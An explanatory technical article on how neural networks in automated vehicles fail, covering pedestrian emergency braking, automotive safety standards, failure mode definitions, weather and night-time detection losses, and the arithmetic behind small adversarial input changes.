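# Failure mode analysis of neural networks in safety-relevant autonomous functions

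## Neural networks in automated vehicles

In failure mode analysis, safety engineers list the ways a component's output can go wrong, then trace each one back to its causes and forward to its consequences. The method was developed for hardware, but makers of automated vehicles now also apply it to neural networks, which are computer models whose behaviour comes from parameters fitted to example data rather than rules written by a programmer. Analysing neural networks differs from analysing hardware mainly because a network can run exactly as its developers intended, on a chip with no fault in it, and still return "no pedestrian" for an image with a pedestrian in it.

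Automated vehicles use neural networks at several stages of processing. *Yes, we GAN* (Uřičář, Křížek et al., 2019) describes the usual chain from the viewpoint of Valeo, a parts supplier. Sensors deliver raw data, in which a perception stage finds lanes, vehicles and free space. A fusion stage merges these into a map of the surroundings, and a driving policy chooses a trajectory through it. By 2019, deep networks were already standard in perception and were becoming competitive in the later stages. Versions of this chain serve both driver assistance, where a person supervises or drives, and the driverless taxis that Waymo and Baidu operate in parts of the United States and China. The industry grades automation on a scale from the standards body SAE. At Level 2 a person must supervise throughout, at Level 4 the vehicle drives itself within defined limits, and at Level 5, which nobody has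 reached, it would drive itself without limits.

### From camera image to brake command

Automatic emergency braking for pedestrians is a small example of the whole chain from sensing to action. A camera, usually with a radar, monitors the road ahead, and software applies the brakes if a collision with a person is imminent and the driver has not braked. Land Line's *NHTSA*, a trucking-press article from November 2026, quotes the head of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) as saying that emergency braking in general is now standard on almost all new light vehicles in the United States. He also conceded that the technology had progressed less than expected. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) summarises the federal rule, which requires cars to detect pedestrians in daylight and in darkness and to brake for them at up to 45 mph. On 24 November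 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that the agency did so because current systems struggled at high speed and in low light in its tests.

Carmakers rarely publish the insides of these systems. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, did publish one. SMIRK is an open-source pedestrian braking system that runs only in a simulator, and its developers released the safety documentation along with the code. It works like this:

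1. The radar picks up an object ahead. A short program computes the time to collision, on the assumption that car and object both keep their present speed and direction. Below four seconds, it alerts the camera side.
2. The most recent camera frame goes to a pedestrian detector, a feedforward network of the YOLOv5 family, which looks for people in the image.
3. If there seems to be a pedestrian on a collision course, a second network compares the frame with the training data and flags it if it looks unfamiliar.
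4. A rule engine applies common sense, such as the rule that pedestrians do not fly.
5. Software combines these verdicts. If the confidence exceeds a threshold, the brake manager sends the brake signal, and in the first release that always means full braking.

At 70 km/h, SMIRK's top speed, a car four seconds from a standing person is about 78 metres away. At the required minimum of ten frames per second, the detector gets up to 40 chances to spot the person before impact, though fewer while braking can still help. One missed frame therefore matters little, and the requirements allow for it. In 99% of five-frame sequences, the detector may miss a pedestrian within 80 metres in at most one frame. Because the radar step comes first, a person who produces no radar return never reaches the neural network, however good the network is.

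SMIRK has no motion predictor. It assumes constant motion, but people on real streets stop at the kerb, turn round or break into a run. A recurrent motion predictor would replace this assumption. The detector would run on every frame, tracking software would link the boxes that belong to the same person, and the predictor would use that person's positions over the last second or two to forecast their path for the next few seconds. The braking logic would then check whether that path crosses the car's. The car should then not brake for someone who slows down towards the kerb, and should brake earlier for someone who starts to run.

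Borg and colleagues consider two hazards: SMIRK may fail to brake for a pedestrian, or it may brake for no good reason (ghost braking). They rate the missed pedestrian as more severe but also as highly controllable, since the driver can still brake. The driver can do almost nothing about ghost braking. Ghost braking has also been reported in real vehicles. According to Land Line, NHTSA has been investigating certain Freightliner trucks since May 2023, after 18 complaints of braking with no obstacle in the road. Some of those trucks came to a complete stop in a travel lane. Lowering the detector's confidence threshold to catch more pedestrians will usually cause more ghost braking.

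All of this holds only within the operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions for which engineers design a function. SMIRK's ODD is deliberately narrow. It covers single-lane rural asphalt roads with clear markings, in clear daytime weather with the sun overhead, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h. The constant-motion assumption therefore holds by definition within the ODD. The ODD also excludes darkness, where NHTSA found that production systems fell short.

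A narrow ODD makes a safety argument easier but requires a way to determine whether the vehicle is inside it. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives the example of a system for freeways in daylight and good weather, which might use satellite positioning to confirm that the vehicle is on a freeway and computer vision to check the light and weather. If the vision component is a learned model, it will make errors of its own.

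### What the three network types compute

A deep neural network (DNN) is a long chain of simple calculations. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers *x* by a matrix of learned weights *W*, adds a learned offset *b* and applies a fixed nonlinear function σ. The result, σ(*Wx* + *b*), is the input to the next layer. In image networks, many layers are convolutional, meaning that they apply the same small filter at every position, so a leg produces much the same response wherever it appears in the image. During training, an algorithm compares the network's outputs with the correct labels and adjusts the weights a little at a time to reduce the error. The detector in the braking example divides the image into a grid and computes candidate boxes for each cell, each with a confidence score and a class. It then discards duplicates based on their overlap, measured as the area two boxes share divided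 by the total area they cover. The detector is a feedforward network, so it processes each frame independently of earlier ones.

A recurrent neural network (RNN) retains information from earlier inputs. At each time step *t* it combines the new input *x*ₜ with an internal state *h*ₜ₋₁ from the previous step, typically as *h*ₜ = σ(*Wx*ₜ + *Uh*ₜ₋₁ + *b*), where *U* is a second matrix of learned weights. The same weights apply at every step. For a pedestrian, *x*ₜ might be the position in the current frame. After a dozen frames, the state holds a compressed record of the pedestrian's movement, from which a final layer computes the forecast. The state lets the network distinguish a person who has just stopped from one who has been standing still throughout. Because the state carries over between steps, one bad measurement can also affect later forecasts.

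A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image (or a trajectory or other data). The discriminator takes an image and outputs the probability that it came from the real training set. Engineers train them in alternation, first the discriminator to tell real images from generated ones, then the generator to raise the probability that the discriminator assigns to its images. Uřičář and colleagues use the common comparison of the generator to a forger and the discriminator to a detective. In theory, training ends when the discriminator outputs 0.5 for every image, real or generated. In a conditional GAN, both networks also receive a label or a second image, so an engineer can specify the kind of image to generate.

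GANs are mostly used before the vehicle drives. Uřičář and colleagues name image translation as the main application, which means making simulator images look real or changing the light or weather in a scene. This is useful for pedestrian braking because night-time images of people stepping into the road are harder to collect than daytime ones, and a translated image can keep the box that a human annotator drew on the original. If the translation smears the pedestrian into the background, the box no longer contains a recognisable pedestrian, and the detector trains on a wrong label. Such an error affects the vehicle only through the networks and tests that used the image. Some GANs are meant to run on board, chiefly as trajectory predictors, where a bad output can affect braking within a fraction of a second.

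### What newer models have replaced

By 2026, research had largely moved on from recurrent predictors and pure GANs. *Generative AI for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey with updates to October 2026, tabulates methods for generating trajectories. The last recurrent network listed dates from 2020 and the last GAN from 2021. Nearly all later methods use a transformer, a diffusion model or both. A transformer computes how strongly each element of a sequence should influence every other, instead of passing a state along step by step as a recurrent network does. A diffusion model starts from noise and removes it over many steps until an image or a path remains.

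The survey gives good reasons for the change from GANs to diffusion models, which train more stably and are less prone to mode collapse, in which a generator produces only part of the variety in its training data. But diffusion models are slow, often needing hundreds or thousands of steps where a GAN needs a single pass.

End-to-end driving models map sensor data directly to control outputs. For failure analysis, this is a bigger change than switching from one network type to another, because it can remove intermediate results, such as the box around a pedestrian, where an engineer could have noticed the error. It is hard to say how far such models have replaced the modular chain in production cars. A table of papers does not show how many cars use them, and the survey describes a market in which assistance systems still dominate.

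Older network types still matter. An NHTSA notice quoted by Land Line refers to engineering decisions "made years in advance of vehicle sales", and a car then stays on the road for many more years. Training sets also remain in use after the generators that helped to fill them have been replaced. Some newer designs still use adversarial training. Wang and colleagues describe RangeLDM, a 2024 diffusion model for laser-scanner data that includes a discriminator. A transformer used to detect pedestrians can also miss one, as a convolutional network can.

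### When a function is safety-relevant, and which standard applies

A function is safety-relevant if a wrong output can contribute to people getting hurt. Emergency braking is a clear example, unlike music recommendation. For less clear cases, carmakers use the hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) of ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles. Engineers rate each hazardous event by the severity of the injuries, exposure (how often the situation arises) and controllability (how easily the people involved can avert harm). These ratings together determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the most demanding. Events rated below A fall under "quality management" (QM), for which ordinary good development practice is enough.

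*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the chip company Qualcomm, argues that a QM rating does not mean a malfunction is harmless. Its example is a hands-off driving feature whose ODD is the motorway. A perception component mistakes a similar road alongside the motorway for the motorway itself. The feature offers to take over, the driver accepts, and the car follows a wrongly computed trajectory out of its lane. The HARA rates this as QM on the grounds that the driver remains responsible. However, severity and controllability are both well above zero, which according to the paper is enough for ISO 21448 to require an assessment of the remaining risk. The paper assumes for the sake of the example that this risk is too high, so the case shows that a QM rating can miss such a risk, but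 not how often it does.

The two ratings differ because the two standards address different problems. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, where something has broken or was built incorrectly. ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), covers functional insufficiencies, where nothing has broken but the function is not good enough for the situation. It also covers foreseeable misuse, but not deliberate attacks. ISO 21448 is especially important for learned perception because, according to the National Academies, perception systems built with machine learning "will never be perfect". Two newer documents apply these ideas to AI components and to automated driving.

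| Document | Scope | In pedestrian braking |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems | A flipped memory bit changes a weight in the detector |
| ISO 21448 | Functional insufficiencies and foreseeable misuse | The intact detector misses a person in dark clothes at dusk |
| ISO/PAS 8800:2024 | Errors of AI elements, whether from faults or insufficiencies | Developers set requirements for dusk images in the training data |
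| ISO/TS 5083:2025 | Automated driving systems | The same detector serves a car that drives itself |

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), is a Publicly Available Specification, which has lighter approval rules than a full International Standard. Its introduction presents it as an extension of two older standards. It tailors ISO 26262 to malfunctions of AI systems and ISO 21448 to their insufficiencies, and it adds a causal model of where the insufficiencies come from. It leaves hazard analysis to the vehicle level and focuses on the principles behind an assurance argument, the reasoned case that the AI elements are safe enough. ISO 21448 applies where safety depends on awareness of the surroundings, so an engine controller that uses AI to tune its own performance falls under ISO/PAS 8800 but not ISO 21448. An annex of ISO/TS 5083 applies ISO/PAS 8800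 to automated driving.

ISO already lists ISO/PAS 8800 as due for revision. The published scope covers series-production road vehicles other than mopeds and deals mainly with machine learning. It expressly does not focus on the details of particular methods, such as deep neural networks. Engineers who want to know how a convolutional detector, a recurrent predictor or a GAN fails have to consult the research literature.

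## What counts as a failure mode of a neural network

Standards and research papers use the same few words to describe failures, but not always with the same meanings. A single example, a missed pedestrian, can show what each word refers to.

### From fault to failure

Suppose a person in a dark coat steps off the kerb at dusk, 40 metres ahead of a car, and the pedestrian detector returns no box. One possible explanation is a fault, which is a defect in the component, such as a flipped memory bit that changed one of the detector's weights. Such a fault can stay harmless for months if no image makes that weight matter. When an image does, the result is an error, which is a wrong internal state. For example, the detector might compute a score of 0.2 for the person, where the intact weights would have given 0.8.

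A failure is an event at the component's boundary in which the output departs from what the function requires. Here, with a threshold of 0.5, the detector discards the candidate box and reports no person. The failure mode is how the output departs from the requirement, in this case a missing detection, and many individual failures can share the same mode. The failure cause is whatever brought the failure mode about (the flipped bit), and the failure effect is what follows from it. In this example, the brake manager sends no signal, and the car may hit the person.

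In ISO 26262, a fault can cause an error, which can cause a failure. Other documents order the terms differently. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) follows the vocabulary standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, in which an error can be a human action and a fault is the manifestation of an error in software. For example, an engineer's typing mistake is the error and the resulting bug is the fault. According to the paper, the terms have no consistent meaning across standards and domains, so a team should agree on definitions before it starts an analysis.

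### The chain when nothing is broken

The detector can miss the same person even when no bits are corrupted. Its training set may contain too few images of people in dark clothes at dusk for it to have learned to recognise them reliably. This is a functional insufficiency. Mickle and Nelson (2025), in *Navigating AI Safety with ISO 8800*, trace such insufficiencies in AI models to three sources: the data, the design of the model and the specification of its requirements. An insufficiency produces a wrong output only under a triggering condition, a circumstance in the world such as a person wearing a dark coat at dusk.

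ISO/PAS 8800 joins these ideas in a cause-and-effect chain, which *Output Type Before Quality* (2026) quotes from clause 6.7.1:

1. An AI triggering condition activates a fault or a functional insufficiency.
2. The result is an AI error.
3. The AI error of one component can propagate through the AI system.
4. At the end of the chain, the vehicle behaves hazardously.

The certification company UL gives an example of the chain. The specification for a training set omits a type of animal, and the model later misses one of these animals on the road or mistakes it for something else. The animal's presence on the road is the triggering condition, and the possible collision is the hazard. In the older vocabulary, an AI error that appears at the detector's output, like this one, is a failure of the detector.

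Dusk may trigger a missed detection, while a wet road makes the miss more dangerous by lengthening the stopping distance. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2025) sort the conditions in a scenario by their role in the causal chain, which helps engineers see whether they need better training data or a lower speed in the rain.

The boundary between a fault and a functional insufficiency is less firm than it appears in the standards. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) counts defects in the training set as faults unique to machine learning. Under ISO/PAS 8800, the same gap in the data is a source of functional insufficiency. The classification determines which standard's procedures apply, but in both cases the detector produces no bounding box.

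### Cause at one level, effect at another

Whether an event is a cause, a failure mode or an effect depends on where the engineer draws the boundary of the component. In the table below, the effect in each row becomes the failure mode in the next row, and the failure mode becomes the cause.

| Component | Cause | Failure mode | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | The specification omits dusk | Too few images of people at dusk | The detector misses a person at dusk |
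| Detector | Too few images of people at dusk | The detector misses a person at dusk | The perception system reports a clear road |
| Perception system | The detector misses a person at dusk | The perception system reports a clear road | The braking function sends no signal |
| Braking function | The perception system reports a clear road | The braking function sends no signal | The car hits the person |

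A wrong output from a neural network does not always make the whole system act unsafely. If the network misses a person in a camera image, tracking software may still have the person's position from earlier frames, or radar data may override the camera result. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) defines a safety-related failure as existing only where later processing does not sufficiently compensate for a wrong model output, so that the system can act unsafely.

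Lists of failure modes become confusing when they mix failures with their causes. In *Failure Modes in ML*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Pai (2019) criticized a published list of machine learning failure modes for this. Many of its entries described how a learned component fails, while others described how its development process fails, and the second kind can cause the first. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* also uses "failure modes" for the types of insufficiency in a model, which are one step before the wrong output in the causal chain. An engineer who lists both "too few dusk images" and "missing box" as failure modes of a detector counts one problem twice if the first causes the second.

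### The argument that networks have no failure modes

The classical idea of a failure mode comes from parts such as relays. A relay's contacts can stay open, stay closed or close late. The list is short, and an engineer can usually find a physical cause for each entry, such as a welded contact. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) and fault tree analysis both rely on having such a list. FMEA uses a worksheet that lists each failure mode with its causes, effects and ratings. Fault tree analysis works backwards from an accident through the combinations of events that could produce it.

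Pitale, Frtunikj and colleagues (2025), in *HySAFE-AI*, a paper from the chip company Nvidia, give three reasons why neural networks do not fit these methods:

1. FMEA and fault trees work with discrete failure states. A network works with continuous numbers spread over many internal units, and a failure appears as a statistical deviation instead of a jump from "working" to "failed".
2. Both methods assume that engineers can trace an effect back to its cause. In a network, millions of parameters interact, and no clear causal chain runs through them.
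3. Both methods assume that a component behaves in a stable way over time. A network's behaviour depends on context, including the sequence of inputs and the conditions in the ODD.

Pitale and colleagues call the traditional methods fundamentally limited, but adapt them and fill in an FMEA for a driving model. If all three premises hold, one might go further than they do and conclude that a network has no failure modes in the classical sense, only outputs of varying quality.

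Aviation has had a similar dispute. In 2023, a joint committee of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE was drafting guidance on machine learning in aircraft and discussed whether a learned model has failure modes and failure rates at all. Pai (2023), in *Machine learning failure modes and failure rates*, reported that opinions split as they had over conventional software. He also saw a contradiction in how the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accepted both concepts for learned models but held that software has neither.

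### Failure modes at the output

*An Analysis of ISO 26262* argues that machine learning has some distinctive faults but no distinctive failures, because a failure mode doesn't depend on what happens inside the component. Whatever is wrong inside, the deployed component can only produce an incorrect output for some input, as ordinary software does. The paper concludes that the existing ISO 26262 recommendations on failure analysis apply unchanged.

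"An incorrect output for some input" is too coarse to be useful, though, because a missed pedestrian and an imaginary one have opposite effects on the brakes. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, a worked example about detecting stop signs, separates objects that the system misses, adds or puts in the wrong place. He also requires the vehicle to recognise a sign's type correctly and early enough to stop. With confidence added, this gives six failure modes for a detector:

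| Failure mode | In pedestrian braking | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | No box for a person in view | The car does not brake |
| False | A box where there is nobody | Ghost braking |
| Wrong | A box around the person, with the class "cyclist" | The system expects the person to move faster |
| Late | A correct box after the last moment to brake | The car brakes but still hits the person |
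| Misplaced | A box to one side of the person | The system places the person outside the car's path |
| Overconfident | A score of 0.99 where 0.7 would be justified | The software trusts the camera over a radar that disagrees |

One error can fall into more than one category. Common scoring methods accept a predicted box only if it overlaps the labelled box by at least a set amount, so a badly misplaced box counts as both a missed object and a false detection.

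This definition deals well with the first premise. The detector's internal states are continuous, but a threshold turns them into a box or no box, and a missing box is as definite an event as an open relay contact. In hardware, too, a contact's electrical resistance rises gradually with wear, and an engineer decides at which value it counts as open. Similarly, Hawkins requires the system to place stop signs within 1.2 metres of their true position, so an error of 1.3 metres is a failure. This limit has to come from the vehicle's needs, because it can't be derived from the network itself.

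The definition is harder to apply to a GAN. When the generator has mode collapse, each image may be acceptable on its own, and the failure is visible only in what is missing from a large set of images. Engineers then have to treat the whole set as the output.

The second premise holds only in part. An engineer can name the failure mode "missing" without knowing its cause, but an FMEA also has a column for causes. In *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning*, Willers, Sudholt and colleagues (2020) at the supplier Bosch consider it difficult and sometimes infeasible to identify the causes of a network's failures, which hampers methods such as fault tree analysis. *Output Type Before Quality* adds that popular explanation tools do not solve this problem. TreeSHAP, for example, ranks the input features by how much each contributed to a prediction, but the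 ranking does not show how a triggering condition led to a hazard. The paper bases this claim mainly on its own scoring scheme and illustrates it with a pilot on a single system.

A team can still identify coarser causes, such as a gap in the training data. If the team adds dusk images, retrains the detector and then finds fewer misses in fresh dusk images, it has good evidence that the gap was a cause, without having to trace a signal through individual weights. Knowing a cause at this level also lets the team work out what to fix, which is most of what an FMEA requires.

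For a feedforward detector, the third premise rests on mistaking a change in the surroundings for a change in the network. The weights stay fixed after training, and the same image normally gives the same output. A recurrent network may respond differently to the same measurement on two occasions because its state differs, but the same sequence from the same starting state gives the same result. The failure mode "missing" therefore means the same thing in every context, although context changes how often it happens.

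Sources disagree on whether a network's mistakes can be treated as random failures. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) analyses a sign detector in an emergency braking system for aircraft. It treats a miss in one image as a random failure with a constant probability, defined as the long-run share of wrong responses to images drawn at random. The randomness comes from which image appears, not from the network, and the paper acknowledges that in the worst case the detector responds incorrectly to a whole sequence. *Planning for Mistakes*, a text on engineering with machine learning, calls it dangerous to reason about a model's mistakes as if they were chance events. Copies of a program fail on the same inputs, unlike train axles, which break largely independently of one another.

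Misses are much more likely to occur in a row when they share a cause. A detector that misses each frame independently with a probability of 5% has about a three in ten million chance of missing five given frames in a row. But if it misses every frame of anyone in a dark coat at dusk, it will miss five in a row whenever such a person is in view for that long.

Aviation researchers disagree less about whether learned components have failure modes than about how often they fail. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) assigns a learned function failure modes and a required probability of failure, and reports that EASA considers an estimate of that probability necessary but not sufficient. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) assumes that learned components have failure modes but finds no broadly accepted way to determine how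 often they occur. A 2024 handbook from ECSS, the European space standards organisation, includes a taxonomy of failure modes for machine learning.

Pai's charge of inconsistency is still reasonable, because the argument for assigning a failure probability to a sign detector also applies to any program that fails on some inputs. In practice, though, engineers expect to remove a software bug once they find it, while they expect a trained detector to keep missing some people.

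### Hard cases

At ten frames per second, a detector may miss a pedestrian in one frame but detect them in the frames before and after. The miss counts as the failure mode "missing", because the detector's job is to report people in view, but the perception system has not failed. Like SMIRK's developers, Hawkins allows for such gaps, asking for correct detection in 95% of frames when a stop sign is within 80 metres. An example from Mickle and Nelson limits only consecutive misses, requiring the probability of two in a row for a nearby pedestrian to stay below one in a million per hour.

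Engineers should still record the single miss, since the same weakness may cause several misses in a row elsewhere. An assessment based only on outcomes would leave it out. *Dependable Neural Networks for Safety Critical Tasks* (2019) sorts whole scenarios into success, task failure and harmful failure, so a drive with one missed frame and no other problem would count as a success.

A missed detection may not count as a failure if the object is far enough away. Willers and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 30 km/h that fails to detect a pedestrian 500 metres away. The car would take a minute to reach the pedestrian, so the miss will almost certainly not matter, yet common metrics count it the same as a miss directly in front of the car. If the requirement covers only people within 80 metres, this miss is not a failure.

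Whether a late output counts as a failure mode depends on how the component is defined. A network defined as a mathematical function takes no time, so its output cannot be late. Lateness is a failure mode of the deployed component, which takes time to run on a chip in the car, and the cause may lie outside the network. For example, if an overloaded chip delays a correct box by 0.4 seconds, a car at 70 km/h travels almost 8 metres further before it can react. A box can also arrive late because the detector recognises the person only at close range. An engineer checking individual frames would see a series of missing boxes, and would identify a late detection only by looking at the whole approach.

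A wrong label can hide a failure or make a correct detection look like one. Suppose an annotator overlooks a person half hidden behind a van, and the detector misses the same person. The test scores this as correct, but it is still a failure by the definition, because the detector's function is to find people, not to agree with annotators. If the detector does find the person, the test counts a false detection. Willers and colleagues warn that poor labels make test results misleading. The measured error rate can be too low or too high, so a team should look at the image before recording a disagreement between detector and label as a failure.

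Unjustified confidence is harder to judge because, like mode collapse, it is a property of a set of outputs. If the detector gives a score of 0.99 to a shape in fog and the shape is a person, that answer is right. But if the detector is right in only 70% of many such images, it is overconfident. Overconfidence counts as a failure mode if another component relies on the score, for example to decide between camera and radar. Willers and colleagues cite results showing that common network designs tend towards overconfidence and can give arbitrarily high scores to inputs far from their training data.

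An attack is a cause of failure rather than a new failure mode. If someone wears a printed pattern that makes the detector overlook them, the failure mode is still a missing box. Cybersecurity is outside the scope of ISO/PAS 8800, but according to Mickle and Nelson, engineers following it should still consider defaced stop signs and misleading lane paint when they write safety requirements. That seems sensible because, as Willers and colleagues point out, an attacker can alter the street without breaking into a vehicle. Attacks do undermine estimates of failure frequency, because a rate measured on randomly chosen images means little when an attacker chooses the image.

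People may also disagree about a scene, either because they cannot tell what is there or because they classify the same thing differently. A dark shape 75 metres away may be a person or a rubbish bin. One answer is true even if no annotator can tell which, so the detector can be wrong, and the best output it could give is a moderate score. When someone is pushing a bicycle, everybody sees the same thing, but some annotators label the person a pedestrian and others a cyclist. Until the requirements settle the question, neither label counts as a failure, and the shortcoming is in the specification. Engineers can settle many such cases in advance, for instance by treating anyone on foot as a pedestrian, but not all. Willers and colleagues observe that nobody can specify what a pedestrian looks like in every variety, which is why developers use learned detectors.

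## How feedforward perception networks fail

A detector has to generalise from its training images to people who were not in them. Many of its failures come from those images. Others come from the arithmetic inside the network or from the chip that carries it out.

### Rare cases and unfamiliar conditions

Training reduces a network's average error over the training set, and developers usually judge the result by its average error over a test set from the same source. Suppose 1% of the people in both sets appear at night, and the detector misses half of them but only 2% of everyone else. Overall it misses 0.99 × 2% + 0.01 × 50%, or about 2.5%. Halving the night-time misses would lower this figure by only a quarter of a percentage point, so these misses have little effect on either training or the test score.

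The same detector, with the same weights, does far worse when the mix changes. If 30% of the people in front of the car appear at night, it misses about 16% of people overall. Engineers call such a difference between the training data and the conditions of use a distribution shift. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (Houben, Abrecht et al., 2021), an earlier survey from German industry and research institutes, lists changing weather, different camera set-ups and changed proportions of object classes among the causes.

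Crash figures for whole vehicles show a similar gap between average performance and performance in difficult conditions. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, found that pedestrian emergency braking cuts the rate of pedestrian crashes by 27%. But the effect is negligible on dark roads, according to Claims Journal's *IIHS* (2025), and most fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night.

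Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, measured the shift for the detectors alone. They trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K, a collection of street scenes, and tested them on 3,134 images of fog, rain, snow and night from another collection, ACDC. Three were from the YOLO family, and the other two were Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions and then classifies them, and DETR, which uses a transformer. The score was mean average precision, which summarises how many objects a detector finds and how many of its boxes are right, over all confidence thresholds. The table gives each detector's relative loss compared with clear days, from least to most affected.

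| Condition | Loss, average of four classes | Loss, people only |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0–3% | 9–13% |
| Snow | 16–24% | 1–11% |
| Rain | 19–35% | 21–27% |
| Night | 50–63% | 35–49% |

The figures for people are more reliable than the four-class average, which gives buses and trucks the same weight as cars and people even though the night images contain only 57 buses and 22 trucks, against 829 people. The experiment has no clear daytime images from ACDC, so part of each loss may come from different cameras and streets rather than the weather.

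At night the detectors failed mostly by missing objects. YOLO11m, the best of the five on clear days, found 55% of labelled people in clear daylight and 36% at night. The share of its person boxes that were correct barely changed, from 75% to 74%. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, cite an earlier experiment by Oksuz and colleagues with the same pattern, in which a detector trained on one street dataset and tested on another missed 58% of objects, though only 13% of its boxes were wrong.

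Lowering the confidence threshold recovers some of the missing boxes but also adds false ones, an effect that Taylor and colleagues have started to measure in work still in progress. For an unmodified YOLOv8 detector, they chose a threshold at which it should miss no more than 20% of objects on clear days. With the same threshold, it missed 28% to 36% at night. Separate thresholds for night conditions brought the misses back within 20%, but the detector then produced between 43 and 117 false boxes per image. A braking function could hardly use such output without extensive filtering. The threshold is therefore only part of the problem at night, because the scores themselves no longer separate objects from background well.

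### What makes a pedestrian hard to detect

Two people in the same image can differ greatly in how easy they are to detect, even though they share scene-wide conditions such as night and rain. In *Safety Analysis of Deep Learning based 2D Pedestrian Detectors*, a master's thesis written in cooperation with Volkswagen, Smajić (2022) examined 21 properties of people and scenes. He trained six detectors on a large set of simulated street images, retrained five of them on a smaller set of real ones, and plotted their performance against each property. The test sets held 145,518 simulated images and 500 real ones.

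He judged 16 of the 21 properties to limit performance. Among the most damaging were:

- **Occlusion.** In simulated images, detection fell noticeably once about 40% of a person was hidden, and collapsed beyond 90%. In real images it fell more or less steadily from the start.
- **A faint outline.** Where the edge between person and background was weakest, detection dropped by 50% in both sets.
- **Low entropy**, meaning little variation among the pixels in the person's box. In simulated images with the lowest values, the detectors found nobody at all, although there were few such training examples.
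- **An unusual box shape**, such as that of a person who takes up more width than height.

Crowding, distance, wet roads and a low sun also reduced detection performance. When the edge of the image cut people off, performance fell by about 10% for the three detectors that first propose regions and about 20% for the three single-stage detectors. Contrast and overall image brightness did not qualify as harmful factors.

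Three of these sixteen properties partly measure the same thing, because a distant person also has a small box with few pixels. Smajić read the effects off graphs by eye, without a statistical test. His definition excludes effects that stem from the mix of training images, yet he includes box shape, whose effect he attributes at least partly to a lack of training examples. The simulation also did not always match results on real images. Brightly lit people were over 30% harder to detect in simulated images but no harder in real ones, and people close to the camera were harder to detect in the simulation but easiest in the real images. A safety engineer can best use the list as a set of candidate triggering conditions to check on real images from the function's own ODD.

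Reflective clothing, which helps human drivers see pedestrians, can keep emergency braking systems from responding to them. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) describes track tests of emergency braking with a dummy crossing the road in the dark. According to Zino's *High-Visibility Clothing Thwarts Crash Avoidance Systems*, the cars approached at 25 mph, with no street lighting or with one of two levels of light on the crossing. A Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of runs and a Mazda CX-5 in 88%, and neither slowed at all when the dummy wore reflective clothing. A Subaru Forester avoided the dummy in all but one run.

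Automatic emergency braking for pedestrians has improved. According to AASHTO Journal's *AAA*, cars avoided 60% of impacts in the night-time tests in AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), compared with none in 2019. The effect of high-visibility clothing ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection. Track tests cover the whole car, so they do not show whether the camera network, the radar or the braking logic caused a failure.

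### Small changes to the input

A detector can also fail on an image that differs only slightly from one that it handles correctly. The reason is easiest to see in a single unit, before the nonlinear function. It computes

*z* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*.

Now change each input *x*ᵢ by some amount δᵢ, no larger than *e* in either direction. The offset *b* cancels out, and the output changes by

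Δ*z* = *w*₁δ₁ + *w*₂δ₂ + … + *w*ₙδₙ.

No term can exceed *e*|*w*ᵢ|, so the total change is at most *e* × (|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + … + |*w*ₙ|). It reaches this limit when every δᵢ has size *e* and the same sign as its weight, because each term then equals *e*|*w*ᵢ|.

A unit with 10,000 inputs, half with a weight of 0.01 and half with −0.01, has absolute weights that sum to 100. If the inputs are pixel values from 0 to 1, a change of 0.01 per pixel is about two and a half steps on the usual scale of 256 grey levels, which few people would notice. In the worst case, however, these changes together shift the unit's output by 0.01 × 100 = 1. If a logistic function turns this output into a confidence score, a shift of 1 can lower a score of 0.6 to 0.36, which is enough for a detector with a threshold of 0.5 to miss a pedestrian.

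Random noise of the same size has very little effect on this unit. If each pixel moves up or down by 0.01 with equal probability, most of the terms cancel, and the typical shift is 0.01 × √(*w*₁² + … + *w*ₙ²) = 0.01, a hundredth of the worst case. Brightening every pixel by 0.01 has no effect, because the positive and negative weights balance. An attacker who knows the weights can choose the worst pattern, which would otherwise arise only by chance. The gap widens with more inputs, because the worst-case shift grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while the typical shift from random noise grows only with the square root of that number.

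The limit extends to deep networks because common nonlinear functions, such as one that replaces negative values with zero, do not enlarge a change. The largest possible shift after one layer becomes the *e* of the next, so each layer multiplies the limit. After many layers, the limit is usually too large to be a useful guarantee, although the real shift may be modest.

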